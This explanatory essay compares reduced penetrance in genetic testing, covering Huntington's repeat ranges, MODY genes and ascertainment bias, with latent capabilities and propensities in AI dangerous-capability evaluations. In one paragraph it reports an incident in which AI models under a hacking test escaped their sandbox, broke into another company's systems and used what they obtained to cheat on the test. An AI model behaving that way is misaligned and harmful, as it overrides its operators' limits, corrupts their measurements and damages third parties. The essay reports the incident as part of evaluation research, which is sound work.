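# Reduced penetrance in genetic testing and latent capabilities in AI evaluations: what a positive result predicts and what to disclose

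## What penetrance means, and what a capability evaluation measures

In genetics, penetrance is the share of people with an inherited variant who develop the associated disease by a stated age. It is close to 100% for some variants but well below that for many others, and a healthy person who tests positive may fall ill at 40, at 75 or never. Positive results from tests of AI models are also uncertain in meaning. With special prompting or extra training, a model may do something dangerous that it might never do for an ordinary user. In both fields, how much a positive result predicts depends on exactly what the test measured.

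### Variants, carriers and tests on healthy people

Human chromosomes hold about 20,000 genes, stretches of DNA that pass from parent to child and contain the information for particular traits. The DNA sequence differs from person to person at millions of sites, and each difference is a variant. Most variants have no noticeable effect. A few alter a gene so badly that one variant is enough, or nearly enough, to cause disease. Wright, Sharp and colleagues, in *Guidance for estimating penetrance of monogenic disease-causing variants in population cohorts*, count thousands of such diseases across more than 4,000 genes. A carrier, in research on penetrance, is anyone who has the variant, ill or not. (Clinics often use the word more narrowly, for a healthy person with one copy of a variant that usually does harm only in two copies.)

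A diagnostic test looks for a disease the patient has now, while a predictive (or presymptomatic) test looks for a disease-causing variant in a healthy person. Someone whose parent has Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age, can take a predictive test decades before symptoms appear. According to NHS Genomics Education's *Predictive testing*, a guide for clinicians in England, the laboratory needs to know which variant the affected relative has, and then looks only for that variant. According to the same guide, a positive result predicts that the person will develop symptoms at some point, but usually not when they will start or how bad they will be. A positive result predicts symptoms this reliably only if the variant makes nearly every carrier ill.

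### Penetrance is a probability with an age attached

Written out, penetrance is a conditional probability:

P(disease by age *t* | variant)

The vertical bar means "given", so this is the probability that the disease has begun by age *t* among people who have the variant. The neuroanatomist Oskar Vogt coined the word "penetrance" in 1926, according to Gordon, Lee and colleagues (2024) in *Consideration of disease penetrance in the selection of secondary findings gene-disease pairs*, which sets out policy for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. They also complain that geneticists still use the word loosely, sometimes for a single variant and sometimes for a whole gene.

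Wright and colleagues write that penetrance is "largely meaningless" without an age. Facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy, for example, is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles of the face, shoulders and upper arms. *Low penetrance in facioscapulohumeral muscular dystrophy type 1* reports that carriers with six to eight copies of a certain repeated DNA segment had an estimated risk of motor impairment of 35% by age 20, 60% by 40 and 81% by 60. A carrier who is still healthy at 40 therefore faces a different risk from a newborn. Of every 100 carriers, 40 are still healthy at age 40 and 21 of those will fall ill by 60, so their risk over the next twenty years is 21/40, or about 53%.

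Those percentages are probably too high because the researchers found the families through patients. Across the study, the age estimates rest on 65 such patients and only 25 unaffected carriers. Penetrance among all 124 carriers, regardless of age, was 79%, but it fell to 57% when the researchers excluded the 65 patients. Geneticists call the way a study finds its participants its ascertainment, and recruiting through patients raises the measured penetrance.

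A low figure at age 50 is ambiguous. Perhaps many carriers never fall ill, or perhaps nearly all of them will, but later. Geneticists speak of reduced penetrance when the share who fall ill stays clearly below 100% over a normal lifespan, and of late onset when the disease simply starts late. Splitting the probability into two factors keeps them apart:

P(disease by age *t* | variant) = (share of carriers who ever fall ill) × (share of those cases that have begun by age *t*)

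Reduced penetrance lowers the share of carriers who ever fall ill, whereas late onset delays illness, so more of the eventual cases appear as carriers age.

Research on a variant in the gene *C9orf72*, which causes frontotemporal dementia and the paralysing disease ALS, shows how easily a study can measure when carriers fall ill without measuring how many do. *Age-based risk estimates for C9orf72RE-related diseases* draws on 1,169 carriers, of whom 1,146 had symptoms that began between the ages of 25 and 83. The researchers left out the 23 healthy carriers because some might yet fall ill and because healthy people seldom come for testing. Everyone left in the analysis had symptoms, so the risk curve had to reach 100% and could not show how many carriers never fall ill. *Toward robust clinical genome interpretation* gives a penetrance of about 50% over an 80-year lifespan. At that penetrance,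 if 100 carriers reach the age by which half of all eventual cases have begun, 25 are ill, 25 will fall ill later and 50 never will. A carrier still healthy at that age therefore has a one-in-three chance of developing the disease.

Penetrance is distinct from severity. Kingdom and Wright (2022), in *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity*, treat penetrance as a yes-or-no matter of whether a carrier has the disease. Variable expressivity is the range of severity among those who have it. Variants in the gene *FBN1* can cause severe Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, or little more than a tall, thin build and slender fingers. Variants in *KCNQ4* leave some people deaf and others slightly hard of hearing. Researchers often conflate the two ideas, understandably, since the penetrance figure depends on how severe symptoms must be to count as disease. The penetrance of a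 *KCNQ4* variant is higher if they count mild hearing loss than if they count only deafness, even though the carriers' hearing is the same.

When a disease is common, some carriers would have developed it even without the variant. *Breast and ovarian cancer penetrance of BRCA1/2 mutations among Hong Kong women* estimates the risk of breast cancer by age 70 at about 54% (margin of error 35% to 72%) for women with a harmful variant in the gene *BRCA1* and 16% for women without one. The variant therefore adds about 38 percentage points to the risk. Carriers may also develop another disease first. In Li-Fraumeni syndrome, one inherited variant raises the risk of several cancers, so *Bayesian Semiparametric Estimation of Cancer-specific Age-at-onset Penetrance with Application to Li-Fraumeni Syndrome* (2017) defines a penetrance for each cancer as the probability of having it by a given age before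 any of the others. These probabilities add up to the probability of having any cancer by that age.

Whether a carrier falls ill often depends on a modifier, such as another gene, an exposure or some circumstance of life. Ciesielski, Sirugo and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the pathogenicity of genetic variants*, illustrate this with a thought experiment about phenylketonuria, a disease in which the body cannot break down phenylalanine, a component of dietary protein. In a population with almost no phenylalanine in its food, the variants behind the disease would look harmless. They conclude that the usual assessment of a variant identifies what *can* cause disease, not what *will* cause it in a given person at a given time.

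### Three questions to ask of a test

In the early 2000s the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched ACCE, a scheme that the Foundation for Blood Research had developed for judging genetic tests (Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, 2005, *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests*). The name stands for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. ACCE became the field's common vocabulary, and *Time to Align* reports that most of the 29 evaluation frameworks in an earlier review built on it. Apart from the ethical, legal and social implications, the scheme covers three questions.

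Analytic validity means that the test measures the variant correctly. Laboratories do get this wrong. Wright and colleagues describe a case in which sequencing software first read a single complex change in *UMOD*, a gene linked to kidney failure, as six different variants. One of the six appeared in 11 people, and researchers mistook it for a variant that cuts the protein short.

Clinical validity is how well the variant predicts the disease. A common measure is the positive predictive value, which the National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) defines as the probability that a person with a positive result has or will develop the disease. If the laboratory makes no errors, a predictive test's positive predictive value up to a given age is the penetrance at that age among the people who take it. Errors move it towards the background risk. If one positive result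 in ten were wrong, then with the Hong Kong figures for *BRCA1*, the chance of breast cancer after a positive result would be 0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 16%, or about 50%.

A genetic test has clinical utility if knowing the result helps. The National Academies look for better outcomes and better decisions than doctors and patients would have reached without the test. A test can do well on the other two questions and still lack clinical utility, because a laboratory can read a variant perfectly, and the variant can predict the disease well, without the patient being any better off for knowing.

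### What a capability evaluation measures

A general-purpose AI model, like those behind today's chatbots, learns its abilities during training, and its developers do not know all of them in advance. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. When the tasks bear on serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping with a weapon, developers call it a dangerous-capability evaluation.

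The distinction that organises this work, between capability and propensity, goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The paper asks developers to assess how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how strong its propensity is to do so. It lists nine areas of capability, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and weapons acquisition. It also calls for separate tests of propensity, named alignment evaluations, to see whether a model pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down.

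Later writers have widened the second term beyond harm. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a capability as what a model can do when testers push it to its limits, and a propensity as what it tends to do by default. More exactly, a propensity is how readily a model does something under given conditions, and it can change with them. Some developers separate the two in their model reports, where they publish test results. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has one section on "concerning propensities" and another on "dual-use capabilities".

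An incident from July 2026 provides evidence about both capability and propensity. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that models in an internal test of hacking skill had escaped their isolated environment. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The break-in demonstrated the capability the test was meant to measure. The models' use of that capability to cheat, against their operators' intentions, is evidence about propensity.

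How much capability a test finds depends on how hard the testers try to bring it out, an effort called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the main techniques the institute uses. Testers can write prompts that break a task into steps. They can also give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, embed the model in a program that guides it through repeated attempts, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have. Shevlane and colleagues add fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples.

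A latent capability is one that does not appear in ordinary use but that some prompt, tool or further training brings out. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had existed for many months before researchers showed that, without retraining, it did much better on some problems when the prompt led it to reason step by step. As Grey and Segerie point out, an evaluation can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt.

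### From capability to real use

A capability confirmed in a test may still have no effect outside it. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants attempted multistage work in a real laboratory, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many finished. Carrying out a protocol, unlike writing one, requires materials, equipment and manual skill. The trial is weak evidence of how much models from late 2026 would help.

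Shevlane and colleagues get round this uncertainty with a deliberately pessimistic rule: treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. As a rule for caution that is defensible, but it leaves out how likely the harm is. The quantity that would answer that question can take the same form as penetrance:

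P(manifestation in a period | capability, deployment context)

Manifestation means that the capability or behaviour appears in real use. The period might be a month or a year after release, and a figure without a stated period would be as hard to interpret as a penetrance without an age. Deployment context covers who uses the model, with which tools, under which safeguards and with what access to the model itself. One model can therefore have several values, such as one as a filtered chatbot and another as a file that anyone may download and retrain. In a given context, how often the behaviour appears depends on the model's propensity, meaning how readily it produces the behaviour under each set of conditions, and on how often those conditions occur in real use.

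Researchers have begun to quantify parts of this. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose a formal scale for propensities, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict deployment risks from evaluations. No one appears to have compared AI evaluations with penetrance, so the comparison here draws on two separate literatures. The closest attempt, *Model Medicine* (2026), likens a model's weights (the numbers set by training) to a genotype, and its instructions and surroundings to an environment.

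## Huntington's disease: a result of 36 to 39 repeats

Huntington's disease causes involuntary movements, psychiatric problems and a decline in thinking. No treatment slows it. One altered copy of the *HTT* gene is enough to cause the disease, so each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Doctors often cite Huntington's as the model of a fully penetrant disease, and that is accurate for most patients' families. In the general population, however, most people with a disease-range variant have a mild form of the variant, and many of them will probably never fall ill.

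### The repeat and its bands

Near the start of the *HTT* gene, the DNA letters CAG repeat many times in a row. *High frequency of intermediary alleles in the HTT gene in Northern Sweden* (Sundblom, Niemelä and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most common number of repeats among 7,379 people was 17. Everyone has two copies of the gene, and the copy with more repeats determines the risk. *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025), a review written for a European network of specialists, sets out the repeat ranges that laboratories use.

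| CAG repeats | Name of the band | For the carrier | For the carrier's children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 27 | Normal | No Huntington's disease | No added risk |
| 27–35 | Intermediate | Not considered a cause of disease | The repeat may lengthen into the disease range |
| 36–39 | Reduced penetrance | May or may not fall ill | High risk that the repeat lengthens to 40 or more |
| 40 and over | Full penetrance | Will fall ill within a normal lifespan; with 55 or more, usually before age 20 | 50% chance of inheriting a fully penetrant repeat |

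At 40 or more repeats, the count also roughly predicts when symptoms begin. *Significant underascertainment in Huntington's disease* (Lee, Weisburd and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from earlier research showing that half of carriers with 41 repeats have symptoms by about age 57, half of those with 42 by age 52, and half of those with 45 by about age 41. Age of onset still varies widely among people with the same count, because inherited repeat length explains only 50% to 70% of the variation.

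To count the repeats, a laboratory takes DNA from a blood sample and copies the relevant stretch millions of times with a reaction called PCR. In one widely used version, copying can start at many points along the repeat, producing copies that increase in length by one CAG at a time. A machine sorts them by length and shows them as a row of peaks, and the laboratory counts along the row to the longest. Other versions measure the whole copied fragment and calculate the number of repeats from its length. The calculation assumes that the DNA next to the repeat has its usual sequence, which Hensman Moss and colleagues say is wrong in up to 5% of cases.

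### Why the disease starts late, or never

A carrier has the variant from conception but may stay well for sixty years. The leading explanation is somatic expansion, the growth of the repeat in the body's cells during life. When cells repair their DNA they sometimes add CAGs, and the brain cells most vulnerable to Huntington's can gain tens or hundreds. *Somatic CAG repeat expansion in blood associates with biomarkers of neurodegeneration* (Scahill, Farag and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two thresholds. The inherited repeat must be long enough to start growing, and it must then grow long enough inside a cell to damage it. A study of brains after death put the second threshold at about 150 repeats. The repeat may grow for decades before reaching that length, without apparent harm to the cell.

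On this account, someone who inherits 37 repeats starts further from the damaging length than someone who inherits 45, and a shorter repeat grows more slowly. The repeat may therefore not reach that length in enough cells before the person dies of something else. Reduced penetrance and late onset are distinct concepts, but they would then have the same cause. Some carriers who die without the disease might have developed it if they had lived to 110.

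Scahill and colleagues looked for the process in living people by following 57 young carriers, on average about 23 years from their predicted diagnosis, and 46 people without the variant. Over four and a half years, the carriers' thinking and mood declined no more than the others', but two regions deep in their brains, the caudate and the putamen, shrank faster. Carriers whose repeats grew more in blood cells tended to lose more volume in those regions afterwards. This association is tentative because it passed only a lenient statistical threshold. The carriers also had about 42 repeats on average, so the study gives no direct evidence about the 36–39 range.

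Some evidence for that range comes from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million volunteers. *Population-scale repeat expansions elucidate disease risk and brain atrophy* (Pounraja, Sul and colleagues, 2026) compared undiagnosed carriers with people who had 26 repeats or fewer. The caudate and putamen were on average just over 4% smaller in 122 carriers of 36 to 39 repeats, and 21% to 22% smaller in nine carriers of 40 or more. This fits a slower version of the same process, but the 4% average could reflect small losses in most of the 122 carriers or large losses in a few.

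### How many carriers of 36 to 39 repeats fall ill?

Researchers have approached this question from two directions, and their answers differ enormously.

To estimate penetrance from the general population, Kay and colleagues (2016), in *Huntington disease reduced penetrance alleles occur at high frequency*, counted repeats in 7,315 people from British Columbia, the United States and Scotland. Eighteen people, about 1 in 400, had 36 or more. The published percentages correspond to seven people with 36 repeats, six with 37, two with 38, none with 39 and three with 40 or more. They then compared these frequencies with the number of patients in British Columbia who had a diagnosis and 36 to 39 repeats. If many people carry a given length but doctors see few patients with it, its penetrance must be low, unless doctors are missing cases.

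The other approach starts with known carriers, who mostly come from affected families. McDonnell, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Age of Onset of Huntington's Disease in Carriers of Reduced Penetrance Alleles*, analysed 431 carriers of 36 to 39 repeats who were free of the disease when they joined Enroll-HD, the largest study to follow such people over time. The researchers counted a carrier as ill once an examiner gave the diagnosis the highest confidence rating. They used the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates the risk at each age from the people under observation at that age, then combines these estimates into a cumulative risk. The method can produce a curve up to age 75 even though each carrier was observed for only a small part of that span.

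In *Reduced penetrance alleles for Huntington's disease*, Quarrell and colleagues (2007) had earlier used the same method on 176 people whose repeat counts had been confirmed by two reference laboratories. They pooled all four repeat lengths and included people who were already ill.

| Study | Repeats | Share ill (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 37 | At least 0.2% of people over 65 |
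| | 38 | At least 2.0% of people over 65 |
| McDonnell and colleagues | 36 | None of 25 carriers during follow-up |
| | 37 | Too few data (33 carriers) |
| | 38 | 32% by age 70 (0–55%); 51% by 75 (10–73%) |
| | 39 | 68% by age 70 (46–81%); 81% by 75 (58–92%) |
| Quarrell and colleagues | 36–39 | 64% by age 65 (56–73%); 74% by 75 (64–84%) |

The population percentages come from a summary by CMMT (2016), the genetics centre in Vancouver where part of the research took place. According to the same summary, earlier estimates for people over 65 were 10% at 37 repeats and 19% at 38.

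All of these figures are uncertain. The population sample included only two people with 38 repeats, so chance alone could make that length look several times rarer or more common than it is, which would shift the penetrance estimate. In Enroll-HD, half of the people who stayed well were followed for less than three years. In an earlier analysis of the same study, *Risk and timing of manifest Huntington's disease* by McDonnell, Wang and Marder, 35 of 403 carriers fell ill, which gives an idea of how few cases the curves are based on. Of those 35, 23 had 39 repeats and 12 had 37 or 38. The differences between repeat lengths were not statistically significant in either analysis, and following 25 carriers of 36 repeats for a few years is not enough to show that their risk is zero.

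Even the summaries need checking against the original figures. Hensman Moss and colleagues advise that carriers can expect a risk by age 70 of about 30% with 38 repeats and 50% with 39, citing McDonnell and colleagues for both numbers. The abstract of that paper gives 32% for 38 repeats but 68% for 39. Hensman Moss and colleagues may have mistakenly used its figure of 51%, which is for 38 repeats by age 75. Quarrell and colleagues also describe their own result too favourably. They call it conservative to tell a carrier that the chance of having no symptoms is at least 40% at age 65 and 30% at 75, but their main figures imply only 36% and 26%.

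Much of the gap between the two approaches comes from treating "36 to 39" as one group. In the population sample, 13 of the 15 people in this range had 36 or 37 repeats, while 373 of the 431 in Enroll-HD had 38 or 39. A pooled figure therefore mostly describes the longer repeats when it comes from families and the shorter ones when it comes from the population.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimates also disagree at 38 repeats, where the population figure is 2% and the Enroll-HD figure is 32%. Recruiting participants through affected families probably accounts for part of the difference. In *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease*, a study of patients and their relatives, 15 of the 53 participants with 36 to 39 repeats already had a diagnosis when they joined.

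Population figures, by contrast, underestimate penetrance because they count only diagnosed cases. Lee and colleagues estimate that about half of the people aged 30 to 70 who have symptoms of Huntington's are undiagnosed. Some have mild symptoms or become ill late in life, and others may avoid a diagnosis because they fear discrimination or trouble with insurance. In the UK Biobank, 148 people had 40 to 42 repeats. Lee and colleagues calculated that 84 of them should have had symptoms by their age, but only 36 had a diagnosis on record.

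The data of Pounraja and colleagues allow a rough check on how much missed diagnoses matter. Across the UK Biobank and an American health system, 1,240 people appeared to have 36 or more repeats, and 64 of them had a diagnosis of Huntington's. Of the 218 people with 40 or more repeats, who should all eventually develop the disease, 49 (22%) had a diagnosis. That leaves 15 diagnoses (1.5%) among the 1,022 people with 36 to 39 repeats. The 22% is low because some people were still too young, some diagnoses were missed, and the software tended to count too many repeats. Those problems affect the 36–39 group too, yet its rate was still fifteen times lower. Doubling the 1.5% to allow for missed diagnoses gives only 3%. People in the wider project were 58 years old on average, so more cases will follow, but probably not enough to reach the percentages seen in families.

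The evidence suggests that someone from an affected family who has 39 repeats is more likely than not to fall ill by age 75, while someone who learns by chance that they have 36 or 37 repeats has a low risk, perhaps a few per cent. For 38 repeats, there is too little evidence to choose between the estimates.

### A one-letter change after the repeat

Part of the remaining disagreement may come from a sequence change that the standard test misses. In most people, a CAA interrupts the run of CAGs just before the last CAG. In a few people, a single changed letter has turned that CAA into another CAG, which makes the unbroken run two repeats longer. Geneticists call this loss of interruption. It doesn't change the total length of the DNA, so a laboratory that works from length reports two repeats too few, such as 38 for a person who has 40.

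*Frequency of the loss of CAA interruption in the HTT CAG tract* (Black, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes 49 patients with this change. Their symptoms began on average 20.4 years earlier than their reported repeat counts predicted. Adding the two missing repeats reduced the difference to 9.5 years, so about half of the discrepancy was a counting error and the rest was a real effect on the disease.

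The effect is also evidence for somatic expansion. CAA and CAG both code for the amino acid glutamine, so losing the interruption changes the DNA but not the protein. The change leaves a longer unbroken run of CAGs, which is more prone to grow.

About 1% of all Huntington's patients have the change, but Black and colleagues found it in 32% of 59 patients with a reported 36 to 39 repeats, including 12 of the 14 with a reported 36 or 37. Of the 45 patients with a reported 38 or 39, seven actually had 40 or 41 and should have received a full-penetrance result.

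Hensman Moss and colleagues report a still larger shift for a related variant that lacks the usual CAACAG and CCGCCA sequences after the repeat. Compared with the age predicted from the repeat count, it brought onset forward by an average of 29.1 years in carriers of 36 to 39 repeats and by about 10 years in carriers of 40 to 55. A duplicated CAACAG delays onset by an average of 3.7 years.

Black and colleagues suggest that loss of interruption helps explain why penetrance looks so much higher in families than in the population. If carriers who have lost the interruption fall ill much more often, their families are the ones that come to a clinic, while most carriers in the population have the usual sequence and stay well. The idea is plausible but unproven, and testing it would take a large group of elderly, healthy carriers, which the researchers did not have. If it is right, the risk for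 a carrier of 36 or 37 repeats with the usual sequence is lower than any pooled figure.

Other modifiers matter less for an individual. Variants in several DNA-repair genes, including *MSH3* and *FAN1*, speed up or slow the growth of the repeat. Researchers could combine many such variants into a score, but Hensman Moss and colleagues calculate that all the common variants together would explain at most about another 10% of the variation in age at onset. They advise against using such scores in counselling for now.

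### Errors in counting

Laboratories also miscount repeats. Guidelines allow an error of one repeat in either direction for counts up to 42, and three for higher counts. A laboratory can therefore follow the guidelines and still put a person in the wrong category by reporting 39 repeats when the true count is 40.

Hensman Moss and colleagues describe a comparison, published in 2012, in which a central laboratory remeasured 1,326 samples first tested by 121 local laboratories in 15 countries. The two counts for the longer copy of the gene differed in 51% of cases, and in 13.3% the difference was larger than an accepted margin of error. The second measurement moved 36 people (2.7%) from the reduced to the full penetrance range and 11 people (0.8%) the other way. Hensman Moss and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancies to laboratories misreading their results, for example by failing to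 calibrate against reference samples, rather than to the technique itself.

Specialist laboratories do better. The two reference centres that Quarrell and colleagues used disagreed in 10 of 238 cases, always by a single repeat. In two of those cases, one centre counted 39 and the other 40. But a second measurement of this kind does not catch the miscount caused by a lost interruption, because two laboratories that both infer the count from length will make the same error.

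### A family with 37 and 42 repeats

Hensman Moss and colleagues describe a family in which these uncertainties all arose. A 52-year-old had had jerky movements and memory problems for three years, and a test found 42 repeats. The family had no known history of Huntington's. The mother was alive in her eighties, and the father had died of a stroke in his sixties. A healthy sister, aged 58, then asked for a predictive test, mainly to learn her children's risk. She had 37 repeats. Stored DNA showed that the repeat had come from the father, which suggests that it grew to 42 when he passed it to the 52-year-old.

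The sister wanted to know whether she would fall ill, and when. A counsellor can tell her that she has a variant that sometimes causes Huntington's, that her risk is far lower than her sibling's, and that any symptoms would probably start late. No one can give her a reliable percentage. Enroll-HD had too few carriers of 37 repeats to estimate her risk. The population study put the risk after 65 at 0.2% or more, and the older estimate was 10%. The 64% from Quarrell and colleagues would be misleading, because it pools her repeat length with longer ones. Her good health at 58 is only slightly reassuring, because onset at this length comes so late. Her father's lack of symptoms is also only slightly reassuring, because he may have died too early to show any.

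Her sibling's symptoms began at about 49, close to the usual age for 42 repeats. If the family's repeat had lacked its interruption, the symptoms would probably have begun around 20 years sooner. So she has most likely inherited the usual sequence, which would lower her risk. But a single case is weak evidence, and only sequencing could confirm which sequence she has.

Each of her children has a 50% chance of inheriting the normal copy and being free of the risk. A child who inherits the other copy may have about 37 repeats, like her, or more. Her sibling's result shows that this repeat can grow from one generation to the next. According to HDBuzz, a website that explains Huntington's research to families, large increases are much more common when a father passes on the gene, so her children are at lower risk of one. HDBuzz adds that nobody can yet calculate the exact chance for a particular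 parent in this range. Her children can take the test once they are adults, and they would learn more from their own counts than from any estimate based on hers.

### Counselling, and the choice not to know

Clinics combine the test with counselling because the result can change a person's life and leads to no treatment. A person at risk should have several sessions with a specialist genetic counsellor before deciding whether to be tested. They discuss what the result could mean medically, how the person might cope with it and what it would imply for relatives, but the person makes the decision. Counsellors used to withhold the number of repeats. Since 2013, international recommendations have allowed them to share it and explain its link with age at onset. Counsellors should also stress that people with the same number of repeats fall ill at very different ages. Some people prefer not to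 know their number.

Practice can fall short of this. Hensman Moss and colleagues publish the account of a young graduate whose mother had the disease. The graduate had one consultation for the test and another for the result. Three months later, at a conference, the graduate discovered that the information about repeat length and onset had been wrong and out of date. No one offered further counselling. The graduate was still glad to have taken the test, and used the result as a reason to travel and pursue other goals sooner.

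Hensman Moss and colleagues propose testing in two steps to make results more reliable. The laboratory would first count repeats in the current way, which takes a few weeks and which the reviewers consider accurate enough for about 90% of people. If the count was 35 to 42, the laboratory would then sequence the region to establish the true length and detect a lost or duplicated interruption. The range includes 35, just below the disease range, because a reported count of 35 is really 37 if an interruption has been lost. Sequencing costs more and requires expertise that many services lack, so the reviewers call the plan a medium-term goal. It would correct false results at the boundary and identify some carriers at much higher risk, but the remaining carriers still would not know whether they will fall ill.

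More than 75% of people at risk choose not to take a predictive test, and the lack of a treatment is an obvious reason. UK laboratories perform only about 20 of these tests a year per million inhabitants. Another man quoted in the review learned that his grandmother had had 39 repeats, with mild symptoms that began in her sixties. Because the disease was incurable, he put off his own test until he and his partner wanted children. He turned out to have 40 repeats, and the couple are now using IVF with genetic testing of the embryos. A count of 39 is classed as "may fall ill" and 40 as "will fall ill", but the difference is within the permitted laboratory error, and he expects an illness much like his grandmother's.

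His reason for finally taking the test is common. People who take it often want to end the uncertainty so that they can plan a family, a career or their finances, and some hope to join a drug trial. A result under 27 or over 39 largely settles whether they will fall ill. Someone with a result of 36 to 39 still does not know after the counselling and the wait. Sundblom and colleagues found 30 people with 36 to 39 repeats in their Swedish sample, but kept the data anonymous and told none of them. They acknowledged that carriers might have used the information to plan a family, but judged that the distress of unrequested news would outweigh that benefit.

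## Diabetes and cancer genes: one variant, different risks in different groups

Harmful variants in the gene *HNF1A* can cause diabetes in young people. By age 40, 98% of carriers whom doctors had referred for genetic testing had diabetes, compared with 32% of carriers who had volunteered for the UK Biobank. Mirshahi, Colclough and colleagues (2022) measured both figures, and two that fall between them, in *Reduced penetrance of MODY-associated HNF1A/HNF4A variants but not GCK variants*.

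The variants gradually impair the pancreatic cells that make insulin. They cause one form of maturity-onset diabetes of the young (MODY), an inherited diabetes that typically begins before age 25. Patients benefit from knowing the cause because this form responds best to sulphonylurea tablets.

| Group | How people joined it | *HNF1A* carriers | Diabetes by age 40 (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
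| First patient tested in each family | A doctor suspected MODY | 661 | 98% (97–99%) |
| Their relatives | A clinic tested the family | 622 | 86% (83–89%) |
| Geisinger, a health-care provider in Pennsylvania | Patients gave DNA for research | 14 | 49% (25–78%) |
| UK Biobank | Volunteers joined in middle age | 22 | 32% (17–55%) |

The 98% is a poor estimate of penetrance because everyone in that group already had diabetes. Like the *C9orf72* curve, it shows when carriers fell ill rather than how many do. The two lowest figures come from 14 and 22 carriers, and their margins of error overlap, so the risk may be no higher among Geisinger's patients than in the UK Biobank. Both are clearly lower than the relatives' figure. For a related gene, *HNF4A*, the order of these two groups reversed with age. By 40, 5% of Geisinger's carriers and 17% of the UK Biobank's had diabetes; by 50, the figures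 were 30% and 21%. Among relatives, 90% had diabetes by 50.

Mirshahi and colleagues found lower penetrance among people who had not come through a MODY clinic, even when they accounted for the possibility that patients have more damaging variants than volunteers. They first compared only variants that cut the protein short, which should all do similar damage, and then compared carriers of a single *HNF4A* variant across all four groups.

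Mirshahi and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in other causes of diabetes, both genetic and environmental, and that the variant multiplies whatever risk is already there. The evidence for a constant multiplier is mixed. Among relatives, *HNF1A* carriers developed diabetes at 11 times the rate of non-carriers at any given age. The ratio was 4 at Geisinger and 16 in the UK Biobank. The paper calls these ratios broadly similar, but the margins of error for the last two (2 to 8 and 9 to 28) do not overlap. The ratios for *HNF4A* are closer together, at 8, 4 and 8 for the same three groups.

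The effect of harmful variants in a third gene, *GCK*, varies little between groups. The gene's protein senses glucose in the blood, and a harmful variant keeps glucose slightly too high from birth. Among carriers, Mirshahi and colleagues found mildly raised blood sugar in 97% of referred patients, 96% of relatives, 89% of Geisinger participants and 96% of UK Biobank participants. The variant raises blood sugar largely independently of other factors, so the way carriers were recruited makes little difference. The condition needs no treatment, but doctors often mistake it for ordinary diabetes and treat it.

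### Why recruiting through patients raises the figure

Researchers can estimate penetrance without following any carriers, by using Bayes' formula:

P(D|C) = P(D) × P(C|D) / P(C)

Penetrance by a given age is the probability that a carrier (C) has the disease (D) by that age, calculated as P(D|C) = P(D) × P(C|D) / P(C). Here P(D) is the share of people who get the disease by that age, P(C|D) is the share of patients who are carriers, and P(C) is the share of all people who are carriers. In *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian estimation to find the penetrance at age 58 for 50 gene-disease pairs. The population estimates for Huntington's disease follow similar reasoning.

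All three quantities must describe the same population. To see why, take an invented example. In a population of one million, 10,000 people have a disease and 1,000 people carry a variant. Of those carriers, 300 have the disease. P(D) is then 1%, P(C|D) is 3% and P(C) is 0.1%, so the penetrance is:

1% × 3% / 0.1% = 30%

Now suppose researchers recruit all 10,000 patients and 10,000 healthy people. They will find 300 carriers among the patients and about 7 among the healthy people. If they divide the 300 ill carriers by all 307 carriers, the penetrance appears to be 98%. The estimate is higher, though the variant's risk is unchanged, because half the people in the study are ill, compared with 1% of the population.

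The researchers can correct for this by putting the population's P(D) and P(C) into the formula. Their estimate would still be wrong if their patients came from a specialist clinic that mainly sees people with affected relatives. If 9% of those patients carried the variant, instead of 3%, the formula would give 90%.

Studying families creates a similar bias. Paterson, Seok and Vieland (2023), in *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants*, simulated studies of two-sibling families, each with at least one ill carrier. When the true penetrance was 5%, counting the ill carriers gave an estimate of over 70%. In a rough calculation, half of the families have only one carrier, who is ill, so 100% of their carriers are ill. In the other half, the second sibling is also a carrier, with a 5% risk, so an average of 52.5% of each family's carriers are ill. The average across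 all families is about 76%.

The usual correction leaves out the person through whom the researchers found each family. This works on average if a family's chance of joining the study is proportional to its number of ill carriers. If families with several patients are even more likely to join than that, the estimate stays too high. In one set of simulations, a true penetrance of 50% came out as 60% after the correction. Corrected estimates from small studies are also unreliable. With ten families and a true penetrance of 50%, about 40% of the corrected estimates were below 30% or above 70%.

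### Breast and bowel cancer in the UK Biobank

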